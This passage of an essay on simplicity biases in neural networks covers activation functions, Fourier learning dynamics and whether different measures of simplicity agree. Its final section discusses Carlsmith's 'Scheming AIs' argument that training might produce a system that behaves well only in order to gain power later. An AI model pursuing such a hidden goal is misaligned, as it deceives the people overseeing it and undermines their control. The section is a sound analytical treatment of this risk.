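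The result changed when the network had to predict the class number with a single output (regression) instead of having a separate output for each of ten classes (classification). These are the percentages of correct answers on the same images for networks with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

| Images | ReLU | Activation learned for that data set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.7 | 79.7 |
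| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.1 | 22.6 |

Networks with the learned curves gained between 1 and 11 percentage points and computed more complex functions. The classes for clothing and photographs are numbered arbitrarily, so a small change in the image may require a large jump in the output. The right answers are the same in both versions and differ only in how they are coded. So the coding of the outputs, like that of the inputs, can determine whether the ReLU's bias toward simple functions is suitable.

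A curve learned for one data set could also reduce accuracy on another. The curve for CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%. A single curve learned on all four data sets improved on the ReLU by only 0.4 points on average.

The ReLU was also a poor choice for many data tables with columns such as dates and categories. On 16 such data sets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. Networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it can represent a jump at some value of a column with a single split, but it needs many splits for a gentle slope. Decision trees therefore rank functions by simplicity differently from ReLU networks. The best level of complexity also varied from table to table, and the ReLU did quite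 well on some.

The largest gains came in arithmetic. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. The learned function looked like a sine wave, and its frequency depended on the modulus. Across 22 similar tasks, a single activation function learned on all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

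The researchers tried the method only on small networks, and large models have other components that might compensate for an unsuitable activation function. The comparison is otherwise fair to the ReLU, because they chose settings such as the learning rate to suit ReLU networks and then reused them for the other networks. The results are strong evidence that no single preference is best for all tasks, but they don't show how much worse a large modern network performs with a standard activation function.

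### Amplitudes before phases

Early on, networks learn more than low frequencies. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes images, rather than the function that labels them, as sums of sinusoids. Each sinusoid has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases determine where the sinusoids line up to form an edge. An image that combines the amplitudes of a snake picture with the phases of a bird picture looks like a noisy bird.

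In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first the network did equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, so it had begun to use phases. The network learned amplitudes before phases at every frequency, so this is a second kind of simplicity, separate from the first.

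How much harder phases are to learn depends on the rest of the signal. The researchers proved that if pixels are uncorrelated and only the phases differ between classes, a single artificial neuron needs on the order of N³ examples for inputs of N values, or about 17 million for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the strength of the frequencies falls off as it does in natural photographs, the same neuron can need far fewer examples, with the number growing only slightly faster than N, even when the amplitudes don't help to separate the classes.

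### How far the measures agree

Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that their scores rose and fell together across random networks. In their 2025 study, they used total variation along straight lines between data points, which closely tracked average frequency. The scores can still differ on particular functions, as the step and the wave show. These are the scores for one step and one cycle of a sine. The first and third rows use 64 points, and the second uses polynomials up to degree 100.

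| Measure | Step | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency | 7.5 | 1 |
| Average Chebyshev degree | 17 | 2.3 |
| Lempel–Ziv phrases | 15 | 30 |
| Total variation | 2 | 4 |

The sine is simpler by the first two measures and the step by the other two. (The 2025 study first subtracts the straight line between a function's endpoints, after which both functions have a total variation of 4.) Average frequency also does not depend on phase. If we shift each of the step's sinusoids by a random amount, the jump disappears and it takes hundreds of wavelets to represent the function, but its average frequency stays the same.

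In the experiments on random networks, a change such as larger weights makes the whole function more irregular, which raises every score. This is why the scores can agree there but disagree here. As with programming languages, agreement about smooth functions and noise doesn't help decide which of two fairly simple functions is simpler.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, offer a measure of simplicity for larger networks. They fit Chebyshev polynomials to the network's output along straight paths between data points, then compute an effective degree, which is similar to Teney and colleagues' average degree. They trained an image classifier with 27 combinations of settings and compared each network's effective degree with its generalisation gap. This gap is the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data.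 Effective degree tracked it more closely than sharpness, a popular measure of how quickly the error rises when the weights change. They also report better predictions when training penalises high degrees.

These results are useful for predicting or reducing overfitting. They are weaker evidence that simplicity is degree, because a measure can correlate with the gap without causing it. Zhang and colleagues also report the version of each measure that correlated best.

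One measure of simplicity can change while another barely does when large networks differ only slightly. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They smoothed its activation functions step by step, which should make it compute simpler functions. In one version of the model, total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout, while their own measure, the model's sensitivity to low frequencies in the image divided by its sensitivity to high ones, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

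Chang and colleagues object that total variation can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. The objection is fair, since 2 sin x has twice the total variation of sin x. But the experiment can't settle which measure is right, because nobody has an independent way to tell which of these models is simpler. Models that favoured low frequencies more strongly tended to do better on images from unfamiliar sources, while models with the opposite preference tended to be more resistant to images deliberately altered to fool them.

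Even if all these measures agreed completely, that would not establish a simplicity independent of language. Except for the formula length of Boolean functions, they all depend on how the output changes as one moves through the inputs in some order or along some path, so they share an assumption about which inputs are neighbours. Rotating or rescaling the inputs leaves polynomial degree unchanged, but a nonlinear change of scale can turn a straight line into a function of infinite degree, as in Norton's example with arcsin x. The parity encoding can likewise make a simple function of bits complex. Agreement would count against the relativist only if it held under such changes, and Tancik and colleagues' work with sinusoidal inputs shows that a network's preference does not.

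Any preference that successful networks share may also come from how researchers selected them. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at today's components by trial and error, largely on images. Networks selected this way would have similar preferences even if other problems called for different ones. This supports the view that the right language reflects facts about the subject, although here researchers found the language by testing, without knowing those facts beforehand.

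### Simple goals

The difference between simplicity in a language and simplicity for a network matters in an argument about AI systems' goals. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training could produce a system that behaves well only to gain power later. According to one argument, many goals would give a system a reason to do this, so some are likely to be very simple. If training favours simple goals, it might select one of those.

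Carlsmith separates two meanings of "simple". One is the length of a program, in a language such as Python, that would do what the network does. The other is the number of the network's own parameters needed to encode what it does. He concentrates on the second because it is easier to see why training would favour goals that are simple in this sense, since they leave more parameters free for other work.

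The experiments support distinguishing the two kinds of simplicity. Modular addition takes only eight characters in Python, `(a+b)%27`, yet ReLU networks learn it slowly. In Mingard's simplified network the two kinds go together, but only because its architectures correspond to formulas in one particular language. None of these studies measured how many parameters a goal takes up, and knowing that an activation function makes one arithmetic task easy tells us little about what lets a network encode a goal in few parameters. Carlsmith thinks simpler goals may well save few parameters, because a capable system would already represent the relevant concepts and would need few extra parameters to make one of them its goal.
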